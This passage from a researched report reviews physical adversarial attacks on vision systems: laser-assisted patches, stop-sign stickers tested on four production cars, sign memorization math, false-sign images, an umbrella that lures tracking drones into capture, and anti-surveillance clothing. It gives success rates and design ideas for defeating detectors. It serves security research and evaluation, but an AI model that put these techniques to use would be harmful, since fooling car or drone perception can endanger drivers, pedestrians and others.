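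Laser light also scatters inside the lens and leaves irregular noise, which earlier researchers had simulated with a standard bell curve. Liu and colleagues measured it instead. They took several frames without the laser, $I$, and several with it, $I'$, and calculated

$$\eta_i = \frac{1}{n}\left|\sum_{n} I' - \sum_{n} I\right|_i$$

for the red, green and blue values separately. Averaging over $n$ frames removes the random flicker from the sensor. They then added the measured noise $\eta$ to the training pictures.

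In digital tests, patches made by TPatch's method succeeded 15.2% of the time on average. Optimizing the stripe together with the patch raised this to 41.8%, and adding the measured noise raised it to 94.4%. An attempt counted as a success only if the patch worked with the laser and did nothing without it. A good model of the distortion therefore helped the optimizer substantially, but ordinary printed patches might not improve by the same amount, because the measured noise came from the laser.

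The researchers then printed 36 patches, each designed for one of four cameras and one of three detectors, and tested them with a stationary car. Over the best 150 consecutive frames of each video, the patches hid an object 99.8% of the time and created a false one 88.4% of the time, averaged over tests with and without the laser. With the laser on, the average for false objects was 96% on a Logitech webcam but only 56% on an iPhone XR. The researchers had engineered away most of the loss in effectiveness on some cameras, but only because they owned the same camera models as their targets.

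Modelling cannot restore detail that the sensor never records. The printed patches were 60 centimetres wide, and their effect practically disappeared beyond 12 metres. Liu and colleagues attribute this to resolution, since the patch was only about 31 pixels wide at 13 metres. On the same camera, a 10-inch patch like the smallest one on Hingun and colleagues' road signs would be that narrow at less than 6 metres. The cut-off depends on the pattern and the detector, so 31 pixels is only a rough guide.

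The attacker can respond by making a larger patch or getting it closer to the camera. A sharper camera also helps, because it records the patch in more detail from farther away, unless the software shrinks the picture before passing it to the model. Woo and Lee's software, for example, shrank each picture to 256 by 256 pixels. *The Outline of Deception* (2025) tested patched traffic signs printed on A4 paper. The signs fooled a classifier close to 80% of the time when the attacker had its weights, but success fell with distance, which the paper attributes partly to the small prints.

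### Success along an approach path

A car photographs the same sign many times as it approaches, and the patch grows, tilts and moves across the picture, so a success rate measured at one distance is a poor guide to the whole approach. Eykholt's stickers did well in drive-by tests in 2017, but the researchers had cropped every frame to the sign by hand.

Liu and colleagues used the detector for the whole task. They drove from 15 metres to 1 metre from the patch while someone aimed the laser at the car from farther away. The 50 metres in their headline result is the distance from the car to the laser, not to the patch. The table gives the share of usable frames in which each attack worked.

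| Speed | Usable frames | Hiding an object | Creating a false object | Changing an object's label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 km/h | 150 | 100% | 85.3% | 69.3% |
| 30 km/h | 50 | 92.0% | 66.0% | 52.0% |
| 50 km/h | 25 | 84.0% | 52.0% | 32.0% |

They attribute the decline to the difficulty of aiming the laser at a faster car, so the decline doesn't show that the printed pattern fails at speed. The hiding results are also partly due to the laser, whose green stripe covers the red of a stop sign, so the false objects are a better test of the pattern.

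In a separate test at 5 kilometres per hour, the patch made for Faster R-CNN created its false object in 50% of the best 50 consecutive frames, 25% of the best 100 and 16.7% of the best 150. Each percentage comes to 25 frames, less than a second of video from an approach that lasted about ten seconds, so a patch can score well on the best stretch of a video and still fail for most of the drive. The patches for YOLOv3 and YOLOv5 did better, with 68 and 107 successful frames in the best 150.

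Smaller patches can also work for a whole approach when the car is slow. *Towards Powerful and Practical Patch Attacks for 2D Object Detection* (2025) tested an A4 patch on the chest of a person who stood facing a car as it approached from 20 metres at about 7 kilometres per hour. A phone inside the car filmed the person. The detector found the person reliably, with confidence above 0.9, when the paper was blank, and failed completely when the patch was printed on it. The blank sheet is a good control, but the person stood still. At that speed the approach takes about 10 seconds, or some 300 frames, while a car at 50 kilometres per hour would cover the same distance in 1.4 seconds.

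*Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Object Detection in Autonomous Driving* (2026) reports high success with printed patches recorded in real scenes. Other researchers now design patches to work across a range of distances or along a whole trajectory, but *AdvScene* (2026) describes the evaluation of physical attacks as still limited.

The distance at which a patch starts to work matters as much as its success rate. If a patch has no effect beyond 12 metres, a car travelling at 50 kilometres per hour passes it 0.9 seconds after coming into range. Before the patch takes effect, the detector may have recognized the real sign in dozens of frames, so the outcome depends on whether the car's software uses those earlier detections. An appearing attack has a similar problem, because the false object shows up when the car has little time left to react.

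## Whether a fooled model means a fooled vehicle

A patch may hide a stop sign in most frames and still leave the car braking normally, because the car's software combines detections from many frames. In *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023) reviewed the research on hiding objects from self-driving cars and found that the studies measured only the detector's errors, never what the car would do next.

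### Stop signs and a simulated car

The team chose three published hiding attacks that had done well against detectors: RP2, the sticker method from Eykholt's group, adapted for detectors; SIB, which Zhao's group published in 2019; and FTE, from *Fooling the Eyes of Autonomous Vehicles* (2022). They printed full-size stop signs with the attack patterns, stood them at the roadside, and filmed them from 45 metres down to 4 metres to measure how often each detector recognized the sign at each distance.

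They then put these rates into a driving simulator. Whenever the simulated car would have detected the sign, the program deleted the detection with the measured probability. The rest of the car worked as usual, including a tracker, a planner from Baidu's Apollo self-driving software and a brake controller. The car approached the stop line ten times each at 25, 30 and 35 miles per hour.

| Attack | Detector | Average share of frames in which the detector missed the sign | Runs in which the car failed to stop |
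|---|---|---|---|
| RP2 | YOLOv2 | 71.2% | 0% |
| FTE | YOLOv3 | 53.3% | 0% |
| SIB | YOLOv3 | 53.1% | 0% |
| FTE | YOLOv5 | 41.0% | 0% |
| SIB | Faster R-CNN | 5.2% | 0% |

The car always stopped because the tracker found the sign while there was still room to brake. At 30 miles per hour, the car must start braking by about 15 metres from the line. With SIB on the sign, YOLOv3 still detected it in 90.4% of frames between 15 and 20 metres.

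The per-frame averages also overstate the attacks' effect. The 71.2% for RP2 covers nine distance ranges, and YOLOv2 couldn't detect even a clean sign in the five farthest ones, beyond 20 metres. In the four nearer ranges, it missed the sign with stickers in about 35% of frames on average and the clean sign in about 24%, so the stickers caused only a small part of the 71.2%.

Wang and colleagues traced the failures to two assumptions in how researchers had designed the patches. One concerned the size of the sign in the picture. Earlier attackers had optimized for all sizes equally, but a camera on a moving car sees a sign small for much longer than it sees it large. If the sign is $L$ wide, the focal length is $f$ and the camera takes $\eta$ frames per second at speed $v$, the number of frames in which the sign is about $s$ pixels wide is proportional to

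$$\frac{dF}{ds} = \frac{\eta f L}{v s^2}$$

At 30 miles per hour and 20 frames per second, the car's camera captures about 30 frames as the car goes from 40 metres to 20 metres from the sign, another 15 by 10 metres, and only 7 more by 5 metres. The sign's width in the image doubles over each of these intervals.

The other mistake was optimizing the patch for distances that don't matter. Hiding the sign achieves nothing once the car is too close to stop in time. The new design, SysAdv, optimizes the patch only for distances from the farthest point where the detector normally sees the sign to the last point where the car can still stop in time, and it samples sizes according to the formula.

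| Attack and detector | 25 mph | 30 mph | 35 mph |
|---|---|---|---|
| RP2 on YOLOv2 | 0% → 100% | left out | left out |
| FTE on YOLOv3 | 0% → 40% | 0% → 100% | left out |
| FTE on YOLOv5 | 0% → 10% | 0% → 80% | 0% → 100% |

Each cell shows how often the car ran the stop sign with the original patch and then with the redesigned one. Wang and colleagues counted only conditions in which the car always stopped for a clean sign. The redesign raised the violation rate by about 70 percentage points on average. It also worked with different trackers, including one that deletes a sign only after missing it in 40 consecutive frames.

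The early attacks failed at the system level partly because they weren't designed to fool a whole car. One of them, an adversarial T-shirt, did better than the others even before it was redesigned. In the simulator, a car hit a pedestrian wearing the shirt in 47% of runs with the original pattern and 82% with the redesigned one. All of these attackers had the detector's weights, though, and the simulated car used software that anyone can download and study.

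### Claims based on a single car

Commercial sign-recognition systems are closed products, and the first claims of successful attacks on them rest on very few vehicles. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) claimed the first successful physical attack on a commercial classification system and said its altered signs consistently fooled a car in real driving conditions.

The FTE researchers made a similar claim in 2022. In their driving test, at 20 to 30 kilometres per hour, their hiding attack worked in 96.48% of video frames against YOLOv5, the detector they had designed it for. They then tried it on a new car whose model they didn't name. The car recognized only speed limit signs, and displayed the limit on its screen after passing the sign. When it passed their altered 40 km/h sign, it didn't display the limit.

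In 2024, another group reported that an image made with a text-to-image model could make one Tesla model detect a sign that wasn't there. For *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) asked the researchers behind the FTE and Tesla tests about repetition and learned that both groups had tried each attack on the car only once. Recognition systems sometimes miss ordinary signs, so a single failure could be a coincidence. Even a reliable result on one car wouldn't show whether the attack works on others.

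### Four production cars

Wang and colleagues, mostly the same group that had built the simulation, borrowed or rented four cars and tested them with real signs. They presented the results at the NDSS security conference in February 2025. The paper lists five models: the 2023 Tesla Model 3, Toyota Camry, Nissan Sentra and Mazda CX-30, and the 2024 Hyundai Tucson. One is a decoy to protect the companies' anonymity, and the four tested cars are called C1 to C4.

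They again used RP2, SIB and FTE. None of the original groups had released their code, so the team rebuilt the attacks from the papers and consulted the original researchers. They checked the copies by comparing success rates in the original white-box setting. RP2 reached 60.5% (63.5% in the original), FTE 98.7% (98.8%) and SIB 84.5% (60.5%), so the rebuilt SIB was stronger than the original.

An outsider can't access the software in a commercial car, so the team optimized each attack on two surrogate models, YOLOv5 and Faster R-CNN, and relied on the patches transferring to the car. They downloaded public pretrained versions of both models for stop signs and trained their own for 25 mph speed limit signs, using a public dataset of American signs.

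C1 recognizes only stop signs, C3 and C4 only speed limits, and C2 both. Testing these five pairs of car and sign type with three attacks and two surrogates gives 30 combinations. The team drove past each altered sign three times and looked at the car's display. An attack counted as successful if the sign never appeared when the driver would need it, which is before the car passes a stop sign and just after it passes a speed limit sign. Without a patch, every car correctly displayed the types of sign it recognizes.

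| Attack | Surrogate | C1, stop | C2, stop | C2, speed limit | C3, speed limit | C4, speed limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RP2 | YOLOv5 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| RP2 | Faster R-CNN | 0 of 3 | **3 of 3** | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| SIB | YOLOv5 | 0 of 3 | **3 of 3** | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| SIB | Faster R-CNN | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| FTE | YOLOv5 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
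| FTE | Faster R-CNN | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |

Only two of the 30 combinations succeeded, a rate of 6.67%. The original papers had reported transfer rates of 18.9% for RP2, 46.1% for SIB and 89.8% for FTE, an average of 51.6%. FTE had the highest published rate but was the only attack that never worked. Its 89.8% matches the average over four detectors that its inventors had trained on the same pictures as the surrogate, an advantage it presumably lacked against the cars.

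C2 missed the stop sign all six times with the two patches that worked. Somebody with two downloadable models and a printer could hide a stop sign from a popular car without knowing anything about its software. RP2 had fooled academic models less than 20% of the time when transferred, so this car's stop-sign function was more vulnerable than the research models. Wang and colleagues suggest that manufacturers may tune their systems to avoid false alarms or take years to adopt newer models, but they couldn't check either explanation from outside.

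The attacker would still have to find a patch that works. Four of the six patches failed on C2's stop-sign function, and an outsider could not have identified the other two from the published transfer rates. An attacker who bought or rented a C2 could identify them in an afternoon, as the researchers did.

### How far the test can be trusted

All the drives took place on the roof of a parking structure, on sunny afternoons, at 5 miles per hour, the speed limit there. The patches weren't tested in rain, at dusk or in traffic. Maps can't explain the failures, because no map would include signs that the researchers had just put up. The manuals and websites for the tested brands mention only cameras as a source for sign recognition.

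Three runs per combination leave a lot of uncertainty. A patch that succeeds in all three could have a true success rate as low as about 37%, and one that fails in all three could have a rate as high as about 63% (one-sided 95% limits). Wang and colleagues calculated that the overall rate of 6.67% is statistically significant, but they couldn't do so for single combinations because the results within each never varied. They argue that more runs would probably give the same result, since every approach already contains many chances to detect the sign. Testing one car three times with all 14 signs took over two hours, and 30 runs per sign would have taken at least ten, during which the light would have changed completely.

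They also estimate that their results apply to at least 33.2% of the sign-recognition systems sold in the United States in 2023. That is too generous, because they added up all the sales of the five brands, including the decoy brand, as if every Toyota or Hyundai used the same system as the one model tested. Testing four cars is enough to show that an attack that works on one product may fail on another, but not to estimate how many cars on the road are vulnerable.

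### Signs that the car remembers

While looking into why so many attacks had failed, the researchers noticed that the cars kept signs in memory. To test this, they parked each car, showed it a real sign for one or three seconds, and took the sign away. They waited 20, 40 or 60 seconds and then drove past the place where the sign had stood.

C2, C3 and C4 behaved as if the sign were still there. Even after a minute, their displays indicated it until the car had passed the spot, in all three runs for each setting. Wang and colleagues call this spatial memorization, because the car stores the sign's type and position and clears them only when it passes that position. An ordinary tracker drops an object within about three seconds of losing sight of it. C1 no longer registered the stop sign after 20 seconds in any run.

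Storing a detected sign is sensible because a driver needs to know the speed limit after the sign is out of view. Because one detection is enough to store a sign, an attacker who wants to hide one has to succeed at every moment when the car could detect it, while an attacker who wants a false sign to appear needs to succeed only once.

Suppose that the car has $N$ separate chances to detect a sign on its approach, and that the patch works at each with probability $p$. If the chances are independent, then

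$$P_{\text{hide}} = p^N, \qquad P_{\text{appear}} = 1 - (1-p)^N$$

With ten chances, the results look like this:

| Success at each chance | Hiding a real sign | Creating a false sign |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 90.4% | almost 100% |
| 90% | 34.9% | almost 100% |
| 50% | 0.1% | 99.9% |
| 10% | almost 0% | 65.1% |

A research paper could report the patch in the third row as "50% effective" both at hiding a sign and at creating one. On a car with this kind of memory, the patch would almost never hide a sign and almost always create a false one. A hiding attack would need to work on about 99.5% of its chances to succeed on 95% of approaches.

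Real chances aren't independent, because the patch, the light and the car stay the same throughout an approach. A patch that fools the camera at one moment is therefore more likely to fool it at the next. In the extreme case, where all ten chances always turn out alike, the patch in the second row would hide the sign 90% of the time instead of 35%. In the car test, every combination gave either three successes or three failures, which suggests that the match between patch and car matters more than luck on a particular drive.

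Memory also can't explain all the results. C1, the only car without sign memory, was never fooled, while both successful attacks were on C2, which has it. Something else must have protected C1, most likely that the patches didn't transfer to its model at all. Wang and colleagues describe memorization as one potential major factor, and the evidence supports little more than that.

### The paper's own metrics

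Few research groups can rent a fleet of cars, so Wang and colleagues wrote formulas that estimate system-level success from ordinary tests on public models. They split the approach, of length $d$, into $n$ ranges and measure the share of frames in which the attack works in each, $f^i_{HA}$ for hiding and $f^i_{AA}$ for appearing. If a car moving at speed $v$ needs time $t$ to memorize a sign, it has $d/(vt)$ chances to do so, which the formulas spread evenly over the ranges:

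$$\text{SysHA} = \prod_{i=1}^{n}\left(f^i_{HA}\right)^{\frac{d}{nvt}}, \qquad \text{SysAA} = 1 - \prod_{i=1}^{n}\left(1 - f^i_{AA}\right)^{\frac{d}{nvt}}$$

In their conference slides, Wang and colleagues illustrate the effect with an attack that fails in every frame of one half of a vehicle's approach and works in every frame of the other. Its average success rate is 50%, but SysHA is 0% and SysAA is 100%.

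The formulas also improve on the average because they are unaffected by distances at which the detector would miss even a clean sign. The hiding rate there is 100%, so those distances only multiply the result by 1. The far ranges that inflated RP2's average in the 2023 simulation therefore have no effect on SysHA.

Wang and colleagues applied the formulas to printed stop signs filmed outdoors from up to 30 metres away. The next table compares the ordinary average over frames with SysHA, first for an attacker who has the detector's weights and then for patches transferred to six other detectors.

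| Attack | White-box, average over frames | White-box, SysHA | Transfer, average over frames | Transfer, SysHA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RP2 | 56.8% | 6.6% | 42.6% | 14.5% |
| SIB | 87.1% | 45.1% | 38.9% | 12.4% |
| FTE | 47.5% | 5.2% | 35.7% | 11.0% |

Even with full knowledge of the model, two of the three attacks would rarely hide a stop sign from a car with this kind of memory. After transfer, all three fall to between 11% and 15%, much closer to the 6.67% from the real cars than to the original papers' 51.6%.

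These figures are uncertain because nobody outside the companies knows $t$, the time a car needs to memorize a sign. The shortest display in the memory test lasted one second, and the cars always remembered the sign, so $t$ is at most one second and could be much less. Wang and colleagues' figure of 45.1% is an average over values of $t$ from 0.05 to 1 second and speeds from 25 to 35 miles per hour. At 30 miles per hour, their formula gives SIB a success rate of about 70% if $t$ is one second, but only about 3% if it is a tenth of a second.

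The formula also suggests that the car test may have understated how well the attack works. At 5 miles per hour a car takes 13 seconds to cover 30 metres, and at 30 miles per hour it takes just over two. If memorizing takes one second and the patch works on 90% of the chances to detect the object, hiding succeeds about 24% of the time at the slower speed and 79% at the faster one. The researchers drove slowly for safety, which by their own formula made hiding harder than it would be at normal road speed. But blur at higher speeds can weaken the pattern, so only a test at normal speed could show which effect is larger.

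### Making a car see a sign that isn't there

The same calculation makes appearing attacks look far more promising. SIB has a hiding and an appearing version. With the weights available, the hiding version is about three times as successful on average over frames, but the appearing version scores higher on the new metrics, with 87.6% against 45.1%. After transfer to other detectors, the gap widens to 64.2% against 12.4%.

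A simple patch may be enough if the attacker needs only one detection. Zhao's group had improved appearing patches by nesting a small pattern for short distances inside a larger one for long distances. When Wang and colleagues added this nesting to RP2, the average over frames rose by 22 percentage points, but SysAA rose only from 98.2% to 100%.

They didn't test appearing patches on the four cars. *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* (2025) was the first to test that prediction on commercial cars. Its method, DiffSign, adjusts a text-to-image model to produce pictures that detectors read as road signs but people don't. On a sunny afternoon, the researchers placed printed pictures in front of or beside two production cars from leading brands and drove past ten times per scenario, while an observer in the back seat watched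 the display. Between runs they moved the car away and made sure its memory was clear. The cars showed a 5 km/h limit or a "children crossing" warning in 97% of runs.

This fits the prediction well, although the sample of two cars and two types of sign is no broader than Wang and colleagues'. Most people also didn't mistake the pictures for real signs, which is what the attacker wants. Of 121 people shown pictures made to pass for stop signs, 21% thought they saw a real one, compared with 90% for a genuine sign. Only 41% thought the pictures were likely to appear in daily life, so most people might find them odd.

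A false sign on a display doesn't necessarily make a car brake. The DiffSign researchers tested this step only in a simulator, where a car with a complete driving system approached a false stop sign ten times. It stopped every time for the DiffSign picture and never for any of three earlier kinds, including SIB. The researchers attribute the difference to the distance at which the sign is recognized. In outdoor tests, YOLOv3 recognized SIB's false sign only from about 15 metres, too late to affect the driving decision, but it recognized DiffSign's from as far as 30 metres.

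SIB's appearing attack scores 87.6% by SysAA and 0% in a simulation that measures braking. The results differ because SysAA counts the attack as successful as soon as the product stores the sign. That is reasonable for a display, which a driver may read at any time, but a car that brakes by itself also needs enough distance to react. The meaning of a system-level success rate therefore depends on which action of the system the researcher measured.

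UC Irvine (2025), where most of Wang's group worked, didn't make this distinction when it announced the study of the four cars. Its press release, headlined "Consumer Driverless Vehicle Safety Deficiencies", said that stickers could cause unintended emergency braking, speeding and other violations. None of the four cars braked or sped up in the test, which recorded only what the display showed. The release also didn't mention the 28 failures. It quoted Wang as saying that memorization makes faking a stop sign "much easier than we expected". That is a fair summary of the mathematics, but the group hadn't tried it on those cars.

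### A drone that follows an umbrella

The clearest physical effect on a commercial product comes from attacks on camera drones that follow a person. *FlyTrap* (Xie, Fakih and colleagues, 2025) attacked these drones with a patterned umbrella. The team included several of the same Irvine researchers.

These drones usually don't directly measure the distance to the person. The tracking model draws a box around the target, and the drone flies forwards or backwards to keep the box the same size. The width of the box is inversely proportional to the distance. If the umbrella makes the model draw the box at a fraction $k$ of its proper width, the drone approaches until its distance is $D = k\,D_0$, where $D_0$ is the distance it was meant to keep. If the box shrinks to a quarter of its proper width, a drone that should stay 12 metres away comes to within 3 metres. Someone could then catch it with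 a net, or it could fly into the umbrella.

The attack has to keep working as the drone gets closer and the pattern fills more of the picture, so Xie and colleagues optimized it for a sequence of shrinking distances. In trials on a drone they built, whose tracking model they knew completely, the attack pulled the drone within reach 100% of the time. They then tried the umbrellas on three commercial drones whose software they hadn't seen, the DJI Mini 4 Pro, the DJI Neo and the HoverAir X1. They report that the attack affected all three, with demonstrations that ended in the drone's capture or crash, but the 100% rate applies only to the drone they built.

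The drones are easier targets than the cars because a drone following someone has to keep updating the person's position and acts on the newest bounding box. A car that has stored a sign in memory can ignore later errors. Each error moves the drone, which changes the next picture, and the attack can exploit that loop. The drone is also following the person under the umbrella, so the pattern stays in view without anyone having to place it.

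This attacker also has a believable motive. Xie and colleagues mention police drones and drones flown by stalkers, whose victims might want to bring the drone down and find out who owns it. Opening an umbrella attracts little attention. An attacker can also buy the same model of drone and practise.

### Self-driving cars that plan from the picture

A newer kind of driving system uses one network to turn camera images into a planned path, without first producing a list of signs and cars. A patch could influence the path directly, and the system might lack the memory that protects a sign display. *AD²* (2026) notes that researchers still rarely test attacks on driving systems in a closed loop, where the car's reaction changes what its camera sees next.

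*Beyond Crash* (2026) tests an attack in which the attacker drives ahead of a self-driving car and shows it a patch on the back of the attacking vehicle. A program called JackZebra chooses which patch to show, estimates the victim's position from GPS and adjusts the attacking vehicle's position to keep the victim on the attacker's planned route. In simulation, it led the victim to the attacker's chosen destination on 34 of 39 routes. The attacker needs a vehicle with a changeable display and has to stay in front for the whole journey while obeying traffic lights and stop signs. This takes much more work than putting up a sticker, and it makes sense only against a particular car worth diverting.

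*Off the Rails* (2026) tested universal patches against four planning networks on recorded drives. On one recording, a patch optimized to cause collisions succeeded against all four. Across all the recordings, one network was much less sensitive. Its driving score fell by at most 3.3%, and it collided in at most 3.7% of cases.

In that study, control patches with a random texture counted as "successful" in 42% to 55% of cases across all the recordings, even though the driving score fell by at most 0.5%. The success measure evidently counts changes that make little difference to the driving, so the number of collisions or violations is more informative.

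None of these tests used a working robotaxi. UC Irvine's announcement cited Waymo's 150,000 rides a week as a reason to worry about attacks on sign recognition, but the study tested consumer cars that assist a driver. Researchers can rent a family car and put up a sign on a rooftop, whereas testing a robotaxi would require the company's cooperation or experiments on public roads.

### What the manufacturers answered

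Wang and colleagues told the makers of all four cars about their results. The only response they report is an agreement to keep the cars anonymous, which is why the list of models contains a decoy. They don't say whether any company confirmed the vulnerability, disputed it or changed its software. The DiffSign researchers also hid the brands of their two cars because of the disclosure process.

Anonymity gives a company time to fix the problem before others exploit it. It also prevents others from repeating the test on the same model, and the owner of a C2 can't find out that the car may miss a stop sign with a certain sticker on it. Xie and colleagues named the three drones they attacked, so other researchers can check the results with store-bought equipment.

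Memorization affects which defences would help manufacturers. A defence against hiding attacks has to restore only one detection on the approach, because the car will remember the sign from then on. This is far easier than recognizing the sign in every frame. A defence against appearing attacks has to reject the false sign at every moment when the car could store it. A company could make the car wait longer before it stores a sign, which would raise $t$ in the formulas and make false signs harder to plant but real ones easier to hide.

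## What has been documented outside the laboratory

The public record contains no verified case of someone using an adversarial patch for gain, to evade detection or to do harm, which is the standard for a documented attack. In the car and drone tests, the researchers put the patches in front of the cameras themselves. The record also includes demonstrations on commercial products and a small market in patterned clothing, which news stories and databases sometimes list alongside real incidents.

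| Kind of case | Number | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations on commercial products | At least 9 | Seven tests on cars, one on camera drones and one on a licence-plate camera |
| Products for sale or crowdfunded | At least 5 | Four clothing ranges, and T-shirts that copied a research design |
| Documented attacks with an optimized patch | 0 verified | Apruzzese and colleagues found none in the AI Incident Database in 2022 |

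The first two numbers are minimums because nobody keeps a complete list. The nine demonstrations also vary widely in strength. In at least three, the researchers repeated their runs and counted them: the test of four cars that UC Irvine publicized in March 2025, the DiffSign test of two cars, and a 2020 test of Teslas by the security company McAfee. In two others, the researchers tried each attack on a car only once. McAfee's best-known result didn't involve an optimized pattern, because its researchers found that ordinary tape was enough.

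### Research filed as incidents

Some entries in the AI Incident Database describe research, so anyone who repeats the search by Apruzzese and colleagues has to read the entries. For example, Hackread's *'Optical Adversarial Attack' uses low-cost projector to trick AI* (2021) covers a Purdue University paper in which researchers projected calculated patterns onto objects such as a basketball, and a model misidentified them. Another report covers the stop sign stickers from Eykholt's group.

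The editors of the AI Incident Database don't intend it as a list of research papers. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database*, by Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, defines AI incidents as "harm events to individuals and society". The editors have since downgraded some older entries that don't fit this definition. They reclassified *Tesla Autopilot’s Lane Recognition Allegedly Vulnerable to Adversarial Attacks*, which describes work by Keen Security Lab, a research group at the Chinese company Tencent, as an "issue". They also downgraded an entry about a newspaper essay written by a language model, because it was unclear whether the essay had harmed anyone. A simple count of entries about adversarial attacks would therefore depend partly on how much press coverage the research received and on how many entries the editors had reviewed.

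Incident databases also include mistakes that nobody provoked. The AI Incident Database's *Tesla Autopilot Mistakes Red Letters on Flag for Red Traffic Lights* describes a Model 3 that misread flags with "COOP" printed vertically on them. According to the OECD's *Tesla Autopilot Mistakes Burger King Logo for Stop Sign* (2020), a Tesla slowed and stopped for a restaurant's roadside logo. Nobody was hurt, and Burger King used the episode in an advertising campaign.

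These two cases suggest that even a harmless error can reach the public record if a driver notices it. But in both, the car detected something that wasn't there. If a car misses a real sign, the driver may see nothing unusual, so databases are probably much better at catching appearing attacks than hiding attacks.

MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems, labels its case studies as either incidents or exercises. In one of the incidents, two people in China got past the face check of a government tax service and issued fake invoices worth more than $70 million. They animated photographs of other people's faces and used altered phones to feed the videos into the system in place of the camera's picture. They did not need a printed adversarial patch because they controlled the phone that was supposed to film them.

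### What Tesla and Mobileye answered

Tencent's research combined several attacks, including placing tape on the road or altering lane lines to change how a car with Autopilot behaved. According to a report in the AI Incident Database, Tesla called this "not a real-world concern" because the driver can take over at any time and should be ready to do so. Tesla also responded to a related problem with the automatic windshield wipers, saying that the automatic setting was still a test version and that drivers could choose a manual one.

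The researchers had also steered the car with a gamepad by exploiting a conventional security flaw. Tesla said it had fixed the main vulnerability with a security update in 2017 and issued another update in 2018, both before the researchers reported the problem. By contrast, it expected the driver to handle the altered road, a position that is harder to defend for a car that drives without supervision.

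McAfee began by repeating the sticker attack from Eykholt's group on a 2016 Tesla Model S and Model X, which used a camera system from Mobileye. With the stickers in place, the camera read a 35 mph sign as 85 mph. The researchers then looked for a simpler, less noticeable attack and ended up with a two-inch strip of tape. The Register (2020) reports that they tested a Model X 125 times over four days with various designs. A McAfee spokesperson said that the misreading was not quite 100% reliable while the car was moving. Whenever it happened, though, the cruise control set the wrong target speed.

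This is one of the few demonstrations in which a misread sign changed a commercial car's driving settings as well as its display. It affected only older Teslas with that camera system and a cruise control that follows road signs. According to a press report in the AI Incident Database, both cars sped up by 50 miles per hour. The Register's account supports only the claim that the target speed was wrong.

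Fortune (2020) quotes a reply, apparently from Mobileye, that autonomous vehicles "will not rely on sensing alone" and will also use sources such as crowd-sourced maps. That may be a good answer for future vehicles, but the Teslas in the test took their speed from the camera.

### Spam, pirated streams and decoys

Spammers have attacked image filters for about two decades. In the mid-2000s they began putting their text into images because most filters checked only an email's text. When filters started reading text in images, spammers added speckles, coloured backgrounds and crooked lettering, and made each copy slightly different so that it wouldn't match an earlier one. People who illegally stream paid sport similarly crop, mirror or tilt the picture, add a border, or film a television with a phone, so that the platform's software no longer matches the stream to the original broadcast.

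Gilmer and colleagues included both groups among their examples of attackers who don't need their changes to be invisible. Both groups search for weaknesses by abandoning whatever the filter catches and keeping whatever gets through. This is a crude query attack in which the filter returns only a label and a person chooses the next change. None of these tricks requires a gradient or a surrogate model. But as with the phishing pages that Apruzzese and colleagues examined, an optimized picture that fooled the filter completely might never have been recorded.

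Armies have a stronger motive and more money, but also good reasons to keep successful methods secret. Ukrainian officials said in 2022 that wooden copies of American rocket launchers had drawn Russian cruise missiles. Such decoys can fool a human operator as easily as a model, so their success isn't evidence of an attack on machine vision.

A clearer example comes from Russian airfields, where satellite pictures in 2023 showed bombers with car tyres laid across their wings. Many observers thought the tyres were protection against drones. In 2024, Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command, said that tyres on the wings make it hard for many computer-vision models to recognize an aircraft. If that was their purpose, a military force has attacked machine vision by changing how a real object looks. But tyres are not an optimized pattern, and Moore gave no success rate.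 The case supports RAND's view that simple means are often available, although it also shows that an army may take machine vision seriously.

### Clothing that anyone can buy

Schneier on Security's *Adversarial Clothing Designed to Fool Facial Recognition Systems* (2026) mentions many companies that make such clothing. Prices in the Mozilla Foundation's *Antisurveillance Fashion Privacy Review* run from $8 for a medical mask by AntiAI Clothing to $770 for the most expensive garment by the Italian company Cap_able. Cap_able's founder patented her method with the Politecnico di Milano, and the company's patterns are meant to make software label the wearer a dog, a zebra or a giraffe.

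Some of these products used a pattern from research in conditions the researchers hadn't tested. Researchers at KU Leuven in Belgium had designed a printed patch that hid a person from a detector. After a video of it spread widely, sellers put the pattern on T-shirts. Quartz's *Anti-surveillance t-shirts don't fool security cameras* explains that the researchers had tested the pattern only on a rigid surface, whereas cloth stretches and creases. A team at Northeastern University later accounted for stretching and creasing when optimizing its own pattern. Its shirt fooled the YOLOv2 detector 57% of the time in physical tests, compared with 18% for an earlier method. But the team had designed the shirt for a public detector, and a buyer doesn't know which model a shop's camera uses.

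Kate Rose, a designer with a background in security, unveiled her Adversarial Fashion range at the DEF CON hacker conference. According to *This Shirt Hates Surveillance*, her garments are covered with images of licence plates and are meant to interfere with plate readers. The images do look like plates, so the effect doesn't require an optimized pattern. Rose told Digital Trends that people don't need to be experts because they "can just buy a shirt". She also described the clothes as a way to understand how the systems work, a more modest aim than protecting the wearer. Critics quoted in Mozilla's review consider such fashion better at raising awareness than at changing how surveillance works.

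Simon Weckert, an artist in Berlin, designed a Hawaiian shirt called Digital Camouflage using an AI system that tested successive patterns against a detector. PetaPixel's *This Hawaiian Shirt Tricks AI Surveillance Cameras Into Thinking You’re Not Human* says that he tested the shirt on YOLO. Despite the headline, the article describes no test on a surveillance camera in use. Weckert's earlier work is a better example of fooling a deployed service. He used 99 phones to make Google report a traffic jam that didn't exist, without an optimized pattern.

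A design that defeats a detector can stop working when the software changes. Adam Harvey created CV Dazzle, a set of hairstyles and make-up intended to defeat face detectors, at New York University in 2010. According to Assodigitale, an Italian news site, he now warns that those looks no longer work. Someone who bought a patterned shirt a few years ago gets no such warning unless its maker keeps testing it.

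### The Toyota and the Flock camera

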